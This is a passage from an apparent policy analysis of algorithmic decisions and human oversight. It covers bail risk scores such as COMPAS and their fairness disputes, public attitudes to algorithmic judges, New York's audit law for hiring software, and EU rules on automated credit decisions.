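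We could learn more about doctors' motives by giving them a conjoint experiment like the Danish one. The scenarios would vary in how many patients die, who has the last word, who pays damages after an error and whether the doctor loses income. If doctors stopped insisting on explanations once the manufacturer paid all damages, that would suggest they were worried about liability. If they still wanted the last word when they knew that their interventions caused extra deaths, concern for patients would be a poor explanation. Researchers could also ask radiologists about AI in dermatology, and dermatologists about AI in radiology. Doctors who would accept automation in every specialty except their own probably have a motive other than protecting patients.

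Doctors' behavior would be better evidence than their statements. Researchers could compare salaried doctors with those who charge per scan, or study what happens when a country moves liability from doctors to manufacturers. Hospitals could also record every case in which a doctor overrules an AI and check later which was right. If doctors were usually right, they would have a strong case for keeping the final decision. If they were usually wrong in some kind of diagnosis, and their professional bodies still defended doctors' right to overrule the AI there, patients would have good reason to suspect that the rule was protecting the profession.

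## Bail decisions: crime rates, racial fairness and a California referendum

Judges, like doctors, can overrule the algorithms that advise them, and researchers have measured the results in bail hearings. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial. The judge often sets cash bail, which the defendant must pay to go free. In many courts, the judge also sees a pretrial risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime if released. Experts have mainly debated the scores' racial fairness and secrecy. When researchers had lay Americans choose between decision-makers, the participants cared much more about crime and wrongful detention than about whether errors fell equally on racial groups.

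### What a risk score tells a judge

One common score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses nine factors to make three predictions about a defendant. A fixed formula combines these predictions with other information, such as the local jurisdiction's resources and tolerance for misbehaviour, to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, a promise to return to court (Ben-Michael et al., 2024, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*). The same defendant can therefore receive different recommendations in counties that tolerate different amounts of risk.

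In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research on such tools and find that most scores in use are based on old and fairly simple statistics. The PSA's weights, for example, seem to come from an ordinary regression, with the results rounded to whole numbers so that people can add them easily. The only working system they could find that uses advanced machine learning advises Pennsylvania's parole board.

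The predictions are better than chance but not very good. A measure called the AUC gives the probability that a randomly chosen defendant who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who didn't. A coin flip would get 0.5 and a perfect tool would get 1. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a review of six pretrial tools found values between 0.64 and 0.73, so the tools put roughly three in ten such pairs of defendants in the wrong order.

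### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known score is COMPAS, a commercial product that rates defendants from 1 to 10. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that COMPAS was wrong about black and white defendants equally often, but in different ways. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk, while white defendants were more likely to be mistakenly labelled low-risk.

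One of their examples was Brisha Borden, a black 18-year-old who scored 8 after picking up a child's bicycle and scooter. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old with convictions for armed robbery, scored 3 after shoplifting tools. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for stealing thousands of dollars' worth of electronics.

According to *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the score was fair because black and white defendants labelled high-risk were equally likely to reoffend. An invented example with 1,000 defendants in each of two groups shows how both sides could be right about the numbers.

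| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| High-risk label | 750 | 500 |
| Reoffend, among those labelled high risk | 450 of 750 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| Reoffend, among those labelled low risk | 50 of 250 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Labelled high risk, among those who do not reoffend | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 600 (33%) |
| Labelled low risk, among those who reoffend | 50 of 500 (10%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |

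The labels in this example are calibrated, which means that each label goes with the same chance of reoffending in both groups. But harmless people in group A are almost twice as likely to get the high-risk label as harmless people in group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains why such a conflict is unavoidable. In any group, the counts have to satisfy this equation:

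false positive rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) ÷ *v* × (1 − *m*)

Here *p* is the share of the group who reoffend, *v* is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend, and *m* is the share of reoffenders who are not labelled high risk. If *v* and *m* are the same in both groups but *p* is not, the false positive rates must differ. The only useful exception is a score that makes no mistakes. In the Broward data, 51.4 percent of black defendants and 39.3 percent of white defendants reoffended, according to *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017), so no imperfect score could have satisfied both ProPublica and Northpointe on every measure.

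A court could equalize the false positive rates by setting a higher cutoff for group A, but it would then release some people from group A at a level of risk for which it jailed people from group B. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a partial solution, which adjusts the Broward scores so that they stay calibrated while the "high" and "low" labels have equal error rates. But people labeled high-risk would no longer have the same chance of reoffending in both groups.

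All these figures count new charges rather than new crimes. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between the groups comes from policing, and choosing another fairness measure won't remove it.

### Secrecy and the Loomis case

*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) argues that the debate over fairness measures missed a simpler problem. Its main complaint is that nobody outside the company that makes COMPAS can check it. The score draws on 137 questionnaire items, including how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. A typing mistake in any of them could change someone's score. The researchers found many people with long criminal records and low scores, but they couldn't tell which scores were mistakes because the formula is secret.

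They also dispute part of ProPublica's analysis. ProPublica had estimated that black defendants got higher scores than white defendants of the same age, sex and criminal history, but its method assumed that the score changes linearly with age. Rudin and colleagues found that it probably doesn't, despite what the company's documents say. They also found that a model using only age would be as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. Their reconstruction is also uncertain, because they had to guess parts of the formula. If the company had published the formula, anyone could have settled the question quickly.

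The main court case about this secrecy concerned sentencing rather than bail. Prosecutors in Wisconsin said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the trial judge mentioned this when ruling out probation. Loomis appealed, partly because the score's workings were a trade secret, so he could not challenge its accuracy.

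The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against Loomis in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The justices reasoned that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report and use other evidence to argue that the score was wrong. The trial judge had seen the same report as Loomis and said the sentence would have been the same without it.

But the justices barred judges from using a COMPAS score to determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. Reports must also warn judges that the tool's weights are secret, that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about how it scores minority offenders.

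In effect, the court accepted human oversight as a substitute for an explanation. Loomis could correct a wrong answer about his arrests, but he couldn't find out how much it had affected his score. The judge had a similar problem, because a warning that a score may be biased doesn't help a judge decide whether to treat an 8 as a 7 or as a 4.

### What 9,030 Americans chose

Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, tested how much lay people care about the racial gap that ProPublica had made famous. In mid-2022 they ran a conjoint experiment with 9,030 American adults from an online panel, about half of whom considered bail decisions and the rest bank loans.

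Each respondent saw ten pairs of decision-makers and picked one from each pair. In the bail version, every decision-maker had three percentages, each drawn at random from 10 to 50. The first was a crime rate for defendants mistakenly released. The other two were false positive rates, the shares of low-risk white and low-risk minority defendants wrongly held in jail. The researchers measured unfairness as the gap between the two false positive rates.

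The table shows the effect, in percentage points, of a one-point increase in each rate on the chance that respondents chose a decision-maker. The effects are larger for loans partly because the loan rates only ranged from 0 to 10.

| One extra point of | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Crime or loan defaults | −1.1 | −4.3 |
| False positives, white people | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| False positives, minority people | −0.8 | −3.6 |
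| Gap between the two false positive rates | −0.2 | −0.8 |

Crime had the largest effect and the racial gap had the smallest. We can use the bail figures to work out how much of one thing respondents would give up for another:

closing a 20-point gap: 20 × 0.002 = 0.040

cutting both false positive rates by 3 points: 3 × (0.006 + 0.008) = 0.042

So respondents valued eliminating a 20-point racial gap about as much as cutting wrongful detention by 3 points for everyone. They still took race into account, giving more weight to wrongly jailing minority defendants than to wrongly jailing white ones. Suppose a judge wrongly jails 20 percent of low-risk white defendants and 40 percent of low-risk minority defendants. Lowering the minority rate to 20 percent would raise the judge's chance of being chosen by 20 points, only 4 of them from closing the gap. Raising the white rate to 40 percent would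 also close the gap but would lower the judge's chance by 8 points. Respondents apparently wanted fewer innocent people in jail and didn't want to achieve equality by jailing more of them. That seems sensible, and many experts on fairness would agree.

The crime rate's first-place ranking is also less secure than it looks. Cutting both false positive rates by one point is worth 1.4 points, compared with 1.1 for cutting the crime rate by one point. Bansak and Paulson acknowledge that they split false positives into two rates but left crime as one. They also note that "crime rate" may have sounded more alarming than "false positive rate".

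Respondents also had to calculate the gap themselves from the two false positive rates. The researchers chose this design to see whether people would consider fairness without a prompt, although the survey's introduction had told respondents that unequal rates raise concerns about discrimination. People who spent longer on the survey, and people with degrees, gave the gap no more weight than others did, so carelessness is a less likely explanation. Showing the gap on a separate line in the table might still have led people to give it more weight.

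When Bansak and Paulson asked the bail respondents directly for their top priority, 54 percent said low crime, 26 percent said equal false positive rates and 20 percent said low false positive rates. Equality ranked second here but last in the choices respondents made. Some may have felt they ought to name fairness, and others may have supported it in principle without wanting to give up much for it.

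Respondents also preferred human decision-makers. When a judge and an algorithm had equally good figures on average, respondents chose the judge 7.6 percentage points more often. The difference was 4.5 points among Democrats and 12.7 among Republicans. An algorithm needed a crime rate about 8 points lower to be chosen as often as a judge, and even closing the largest possible racial gap would not have offset the preference for judges.

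This average combines groups with opposite preferences. A third of respondents believed that algorithms are both fairer and better at preventing crime in real life, and they chose the algorithm 56 percent of the time. Another 40 percent believed the same of judges, and they chose the judge 63 percent of the time. Much of the preference for humans may therefore come from beliefs about who performs better, in which case good evidence could change it.

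The experiment did not include explanations or judges advised by an algorithm. Some respondents may have chosen the human because they assumed a judge would give reasons and listen to the defendant, but we can't tell how many.

### California votes on cash bail

Two years before that experiment, in November 2020, Californians voted on a 2018 law that would have replaced cash bail with a system that relied on risk scores. The bail industry had collected enough signatures to put the law on hold and force the referendum, Proposition 25. Voters rejected the law by 9,358,226 votes (56.4 percent) to 7,232,380 (43.6 percent), according to the count in GameTimePA's *2020 California Proposition 25* (2020).

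Voters had to accept or reject the whole law, so the result does not show what they thought of the risk scores alone. The headline of EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020) came close to presenting it as a public verdict on algorithms. EPIC is a privacy group that has long criticised the scores. KQED's *Voters reject Proposition 25 preserving cash bail in California* describes the law's other provisions. Most people arrested for misdemeanours would have gone free automatically, and people accused of violent crimes would have stayed in jail with no option to pay for release. Judges would have received the scores as advice and still made the final decision.

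People could have voted no because they liked cash bail, opposed automatic release, or objected to the cost, which the official estimate put in the mid hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They might not have known that the new system involved an algorithm, because the official summary, as recorded in *Referendum on Law That Replaced Money Bail with System Based on Public* (2020), described it only as a "system based on public safety and flight risk".

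Bansak and Paulson say that the campaign against the law cost roughly $10 million and portrayed the algorithms' scores as discriminatory. The bail industry had a financial interest in defeating the law, but HuffPost reported that Human Rights Watch and an affiliate of the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed it. According to JURIST's *California rejects proposition to end cash bail* (2020), the Advancement Project argued that the law would free people who were in jail only because they were poor. Civil rights groups therefore disagreed about which system would treat black defendants worse.

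Some opponents distrusted the judges as much as the scores. JURIST quotes the news site KNOCK.LA, which feared that judges would decide arbitrarily whom to detain. Someone who voted no for that reason was rejecting human discretion, so the result is poor evidence that the public wanted more human oversight.

VentureBeat's *Californians reject Prop 25 push to replace cash bail with algorithms* reports that numerous California counties already used the scores before the vote. Rejecting the law left them in place alongside cash bail.

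### Does a clearer score predict worse?

Neither side of the referendum had to choose between an accurate score and an explainable one, and there is good evidence that courts don't have to either. Dressel and Farid showed in 2018 that a model using only a defendant's age and number of past convictions predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which has 137 items.

They also asked 400 online volunteers to predict whether real defendants would reoffend. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the volunteers were right 62 percent of the time and COMPAS 65 percent. But the volunteers had an unusual advantage because they learned after each case whether they had been right. Lin and colleagues reproduced the result but found that algorithms did better than people on three other datasets. So lay people are probably not as good as algorithms in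 general, but the simple model's success doesn't depend on how well lay people predict.

*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) made a broader comparison with records from Florida and Kentucky. Black-box models did not do significantly better than interpretable ones in any of twelve tests, which covered six kinds of crime, each predicted over six months and over two years. Several interpretable models also beat COMPAS and the PSA in the places the models were built for, and some fit in a one-page table. Models built in one state tended to do worse in the other, so a county would gain more accuracy by using local data than by buying a more complicated model.

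A plausible reason, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, is that a court's records, unlike images or text, contain only a short list of facts, such as age, past convictions and current charges, so there may be few complicated patterns for a black box to find. This also fits Babic and Cohen's argument in *Algorithmic Explainability* (2023) that interpretable models are less accurate than black boxes in some fields, including parts of medicine.

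In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) compared black-box and interpretable models on two tasks, predicting which Portuguese students would fail and which houses near Seattle would sell for a high price. They deliberately left out criminal justice because they wanted to study only uses of machine learning that they considered ethical. The best black-box and interpretable models were within about one percentage point of each other in overall accuracy.

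When they looked only at the quarter of cases that each model ranked highest, there was still no difference for students, but for houses the best black box was correct in about 85 percent of cases and the best interpretable model in about 78 percent. If a court could detain only the riskiest 250 of 1,000 defendants, a difference of that size would mean 17 or 18 more people wrongly jailed under the interpretable model. Bail data may not behave like house prices, but a court choosing between models should check each one's errors among the people the court would detain.

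Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understood the interpretable models better. They asked 336 people who worked in education or property to predict a model's answers and name its most important factor. On average, people did no better with interpretable models than with black boxes, and found the interpretable ones more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree picked the factor at the top, whether or not it mattered most. So a published formula would help a defence lawyer or a researcher more than it would help most defendants, who would still need someone to explain it.

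Explaining bail decisions seems to reduce their accuracy little or not at all. The British jurors who considered offenders could choose a system with 95 percent accuracy and no explanation, but no existing risk score is close to that accurate. COMPAS is opaque because a company keeps its formula secret, and a court can avoid this by using a published score.

### What happens when judges overrule the score

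*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised trial of a risk score in real bail hearings. The judge saw the PSA's scores and recommendation in randomly chosen cases and decided the others without them. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the trial covered 1,891 cases, and judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70 percent of the time. The score made no significant difference to how often judges were too harsh or too lenient.

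Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the PSA's recommendations with decisions that judges made alone, and found that the PSA did worse. It recommended cash bail for more people who would not have reoffended. If judges had always followed it, more of these defendants would have had to find the money or stay in jail, so the judges' power to overrule the score probably protected people in this trial.

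Judges performed worse in other studies. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe work by Kleinberg and colleagues, who found that judges released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 percent risk. Strict judges jailed extra defendants at every level of risk rather than concentrating on the most dangerous. In a simulation, a machine-learning model could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 percent. These figures are best treated as upper limits because the simulation had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, which nobody can observe.

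Some judges overrule scores much better than others. In a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, also covered in the review, a minority did better than the algorithm. They seemed to use details the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances, well. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address is a weak predictor of misbehavior before trial. Courts, like hospitals, could record overrides and check which were right, but judges might resist having their individual mistakes exposed.

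Overrides can also undo the consistency a score is meant to bring. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia, who receive a similar score at sentencing, departed from its advice in ways that led to longer sentences for black offenders. Wang and colleagues recount that the PSA seemed to widen the racial gap in pretrial release in Kentucky. Within each county, release increased by similar amounts for black and white defendants. But judges in different counties used the score differently, and release increased more for white defendants across the state.

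People who prefer a human judge to an algorithm probably aren't thinking of these differences. The Loomis decision relies on judges to guard against bad scores, but defendants can't choose a judge who does this well.

### Bail in 2026

Risk scores have changed American courts less than either their supporters or their critics expected. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the scores have had modest effects at most, and find no sign that judges rely on them too heavily. In Virginia, the scores' influence declined over time.

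Much of the current argument about bail is over money rather than risk scores. *Harris County's cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that a ruling in October 2026 left in place a policy the Texas county adopted after a 2019 settlement. Judges in Los Angeles still set cash bail. *Some court-watchers say LA judges are setting higher bail for Latinos* (Hernández, 2026) reports a campaign group's finding that average bail was more than 15 times higher for Latino defendants than for white ones. The finding has big caveats, and a few very large sums can distort an average. But a judge who sets bail without a score can be as hard to check as COMPAS, and a defendant who asks why her bail is so high may get no better answer than Loomis did.

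## Hiring: New York's audit law and what applicants want

Rejected job applicants often get only a form email, even when software helped make the decision. New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). The city passed the requirement, Local Law 144, in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers must publish how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races, but they don't have to show that it picks good employees or tell applicants why they were rejected.

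### Which tools the law covers

The law covers software that screens job applicants or employees seeking promotion, if a computer at least partly determined which facts matter and how much. A points system that a manager wrote by hand is therefore exempt. The law also applies only when the employer relies heavily on the result. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) lists three ways this can happen: using the tool's score alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including human judgement.

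An employer can therefore avoid the law by keeping a person involved. If a recruiter gives the score and her own reading of the CV equal weight, the employer needs no audit. Outsiders can't see how much weight she gives the score.

Employers covered by the law must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and say which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the company's careers page is enough, according to the department's guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The notice must also explain how to request a different selection process, if one is available. The city's rule doesn't require employers to offer an alternative, although DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) calls this a right to "opt out".

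### How an auditor calculates an impact ratio

Every year, an independent auditor must compare how often the tool selects people from each group. Suppose that 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the tool picks 80 of the men and 45 of the women for interview:

men's selection rate = 80 ÷ 200 = 40%

women's selection rate = 45 ÷ 150 = 30%

women's impact ratio = 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75

The group with the highest selection rate has a ratio of 1. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so this employer could publish its 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. The auditor also calculates ratios for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Asian women, but doesn't have to do so for age or disability.

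When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 and 18 of them are men, the selection rates are 18 percent for men and 2 percent for women, and the ratio is 0.11.

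Even a reliable impact ratio doesn't measure accuracy. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would pass easily because every group would have about the same chance, but its decisions would be completely inconsistent. And a woman who learns that her group's ratio is 0.75 still doesn't know why the tool rejected her.

### How many employers comply

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because some may not have used automated hiring tools and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs.

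In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found 116 published audits, from 31 organisations, in a search lasting more than a year. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. The true figures could be worse, because 83 percent of the audits were missing race or sex data for some applicants.

Missing data can change a ratio a lot. Suppose another 50 people applied for the job in our example without stating their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 200 and their impact ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.56. If the tool instead selected all 50, the ratio would rise to 1.19, and men would be the disadvantaged group. Gerchick and colleagues made similar calculations for the real audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case.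 When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure was 28 percent.

Some audits had little connection to how anyone used the tool. At least one relied on invented applicants whose scores came from a random number generator. Employers may also pool their data, so a company can post an audit that includes hardly any of its own applicants.

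An overall figure can hide problems too. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examines a public employment agency in Barcelona, where women made up 51.5 percent of registered jobseekers and 49.8 percent of those hired. An audit of these overall shares alone would have found no significant gap. But the ratio between the sexes' shortlisting rates was 0.79 for jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.76 for full-time jobs.

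The city has done little to find violations. In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that three quarters of the test calls the auditors made to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the right department. That department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same set.

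The department relied on complaints, which works poorly for this law. The department asks people who complain for the name and type of the tool, but applicants whose employer never sent a notice can't easily find out that one was used. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, tells companies to expect tougher enforcement from a new commissioner with more staff and money, and to list their automated hiring tools.

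### Colorado's law and the case against Workday

In 2024 Colorado's legislators passed a much broader law that gave people more of what New York's leaves out. It was closer to the approach of the EU, which classes recruitment systems as high-risk. As passed, the law would require an employer that used a high-risk AI system to help reject an applicant to state the main reasons, let the applicant correct wrong data, and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. In 2025 legislators failed to agree on how to rewrite the law and postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026. Illinois has a simpler law, which since January 2026 has required employers to give notice when they use AI and banned them from using it in discriminatory ways (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

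Mobley v. Workday is a lawsuit over whether the company that supplies hiring software can be liable as well as the employer. Under Local Law 144, only the employer is responsible for the audit. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed his main claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent. In 2025 she let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

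*AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still listed the case in October among those testing who is liable. It also describes a suit against another supplier, Eightfold AI, over whether applicants' scores count as consumer reports, as credit reports do. If they do, applicants could ask to see their reports and dispute mistakes, which would help them more than an impact ratio does.

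### What applicants say and what they choose

In December 2022, the Pew Research Center surveyed 11,004 American adults about AI in hiring. The resulting report, *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023), found that 71 percent opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision and 7 percent were in favour. Two thirds said they wouldn't want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. Yet 47 percent thought AI would be better than humans at treating all applicants the same way, and only 15 percent thought it would be worse. As in the British liver survey, many people expected AI to be consistent but didn't want it to make the decision.

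Some people act on these objections. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, in which about a quarter fewer took part when they learned that AI would match them with employers. But that is much smaller than the two thirds in Pew's survey, and in another experiment most applicants chose to deal with an AI.

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly divided the 67,056 eligible applications into three groups. A human recruiter interviewed applicants in the first group, an AI voice agent interviewed those in the second, and those in the third could choose between the two. The AI identified itself at the start and said that a human would review the interview and decide. Recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview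 and a standardised test.

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Accepted the offer, among those who received one | 93.64% | 92.14% |
| Interviews covering at least ten topics | 25% | 50% |
| Reported gender discrimination in a later survey | 5.98% | 3.30% |

Applicants in the AI group were also 18 percent more likely to start a job and 17 percent more likely to start one and stay for at least a month. The small difference in acceptance rates could be due to chance. The firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) attribute much of the AI's success to its varying less from one interview to the next while still adapting its questions to the applicant. The discrimination figures are less reliable, because only 14 percent of the applicants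 invited to the survey completed it. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the study.

Of the applicants who made a choice, 78 percent chose the AI over a human interviewer. They knew a human would make the final decision, so this is consistent with Pew's finding that 71 percent opposed letting AI make that decision. Other research suggests that applicants value human oversight. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes two studies in which people thought better of an employer if a manager reviewed the AI's rejections.

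Convenience probably mattered too. Applicants could speak to the AI almost immediately, while a recruiter might make them wait. People who need work may take the quicker interview even if they would vote to ban AI interviews. Among survey respondents who had been given the choice and expected AI to harm them at work, 65 percent chose the AI interviewer. The procedure may also have nudged people towards the AI, because it phoned anyone who hadn't chosen in time, explained how it worked and asked whom they preferred. Among applicants who came to a recruitment centre, where a recruiter asked them in person, the share choosing the AI was lower than overall, at 69 percent.

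The type of interview and job could also affect the result. A full AI interview in the Philippines took only 10 to 20 minutes. When employers in *Better Together* (2025) invited applicants to an AI interview of 30 to 40 minutes, only about a quarter completed it. Call-centre applicants in the Philippines may also feel differently about AI than the American public does.

Letting applicants choose their interviewer can also harm the people the choice is meant to help. The applicants who chose the AI scored lower, on average, on the language and analytical tests. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model, based on the same experiment, in which employers learn to treat the choice as a sign of ability. In that model, weaker applicants do worse than they would if the employer assigned interviewers at random.

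### Does a rejected applicant need to know the rules?

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people need explanations from institutions that have power over important parts of their lives. She bases this on what she calls "informed self-advocacy", people's ability to look after their own interests when they deal with an institution. They can plan how to meet the rules if they know what the rules are, and they can contest mistakes and hold someone responsible if they know how the institution applied them.

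Suppose an accountant named Leila takes two years off to care for her father, then applies for 60 jobs. A screening tool rejects her each time because it marks down recent gaps in employment. If she knew this, she could take a short contract before applying again. If the tool had instead misread a date and turned a two-month gap into two years, knowing that would let her ask the employers to correct it. Under Local Law 144, she might get a notice that the tool assesses "experience" and a table showing that it selects women about as often as men, but neither would help her plan or contest the decision.

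An applicant needs to know the criteria in order to plan, ideally before she applies, and an employer could publish them without explaining individual rejections. To contest a mistake, she needs to know how the tool read her CV and have a way to appeal, which Sarah Meredith lacked with Britain's liver score.

One objection to disclosing hiring criteria is that applicants will cheat. *Better Together* cites research in which 60 percent of jobseekers admitted claiming in-demand skills they didn't have. If an employer announces that its tool looks for a certain software package, more people will list it, and honest applicants will lose out. This is a good reason not to publish every keyword, but a much weaker reason to withhold criteria an employer can check, such as a professional licence, because applicants would have to get the licence to qualify.

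Vredenburgh's argument is stronger for a widely used tool than for a single manager with odd preferences. If one recruiter marks down Leila's gap, she can try another, but 60 employers that use the same tool with the same settings will all mark it down. Mobley's complaint is partly about this. It is also a reason to want explanations from the tool even though human recruiters rarely give them. Only one of the 36 British jurors, however, wanted AI to explain decisions that a human wouldn't normally explain.

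Even so, an explanation will often disappoint applicants. When 300 people apply for one job, most are rejected because somebody else scored higher. That may be why most of the jurors settled for a partial explanation in recruitment.

### What is an accurate hiring decision?

People who would give up Leila's explanation for a more accurate tool need to say what they mean by accurate. If developers train a tool on past hiring decisions, the obvious measure is how often it matches the recruiters' choices. But in the Philippine experiment, only 8.7 percent of applicants assigned to a human interviewer received an offer, so a program that rejected everyone would have matched the recruiters' choices 91.3 percent of the time.

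A better program would agree with recruiters more often, but it would also copy their prejudices. In 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned a recruiting tool because it had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". The tool had been trained on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. If the company's recruiters had favoured men, marking down those CVs may have made the tool better at predicting their choices.

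Employers could instead measure how well people do in the job, but they can't observe this for applicants they reject, just as courts can't observe how defendants they jail would have behaved if released. In the human-interviewer group, 12,378 of the 13,557 applications led to no offer. A firm that never hires people with gaps in their employment can't learn whether those applicants would have done well.

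The employer also has to decide what counts as doing well in the job. Managers' ratings may reflect their own biases. Staying for a month matters to a call centre that constantly loses workers, but it is a poor guide to who would make a good accountant. New information can change who looks like a good choice. In *Better Together*, recruiters who saw reports from AI interviews chose people with weaker CV scores but higher AI ratings of their skills. Many of those choices would count as mistakes if judged by CV scores alone.

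Experiments can avoid some of these problems. Jabarian and Henkel didn't need to know which applicants deserved a job, because they could compare how many people in each randomly chosen group started work and stayed. An employer could test a screening tool similarly by interviewing a random sample of the applicants it rejects, without telling the interviewers about the rejections, and hiring the best of them. If those employees did as well as the ones the tool had recommended, the employer would know the tool was rejecting good people. Local Law 144 doesn't require auditors to run this kind of test.

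## European law on explanation and human oversight

New York's audit law requires neither an explanation for rejected applicants nor a test of accuracy. Two European laws go further on both points. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people rights over how organisations use their data. The AI Act of 2024 puts duties on the companies that develop AI systems (providers) and the organisations that use them (deployers). Its main duties cover "high-risk" systems, including those that score borrowers or rank job applicants, but most of these won't apply until December 2027 or later.

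### The GDPR's rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, such as refusing them a loan. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In all three cases, the person must be able to request human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

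Article 15 lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant an explanation of her own case or only a general description of the system. The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, an introductory passage that guides judges but creates no rights by itself. Two court cases over credit scores have since made both articles much clearer.

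### A refused loan in Germany

In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered the case of a woman known as OQ. A lender had turned her down after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to delete some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

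If SCHUFA was right, nobody could be made to explain the score to OQ. SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated the score, said that the lender had made the decision, but the lender generally wouldn't know how the score worked. The judges closed this gap by holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

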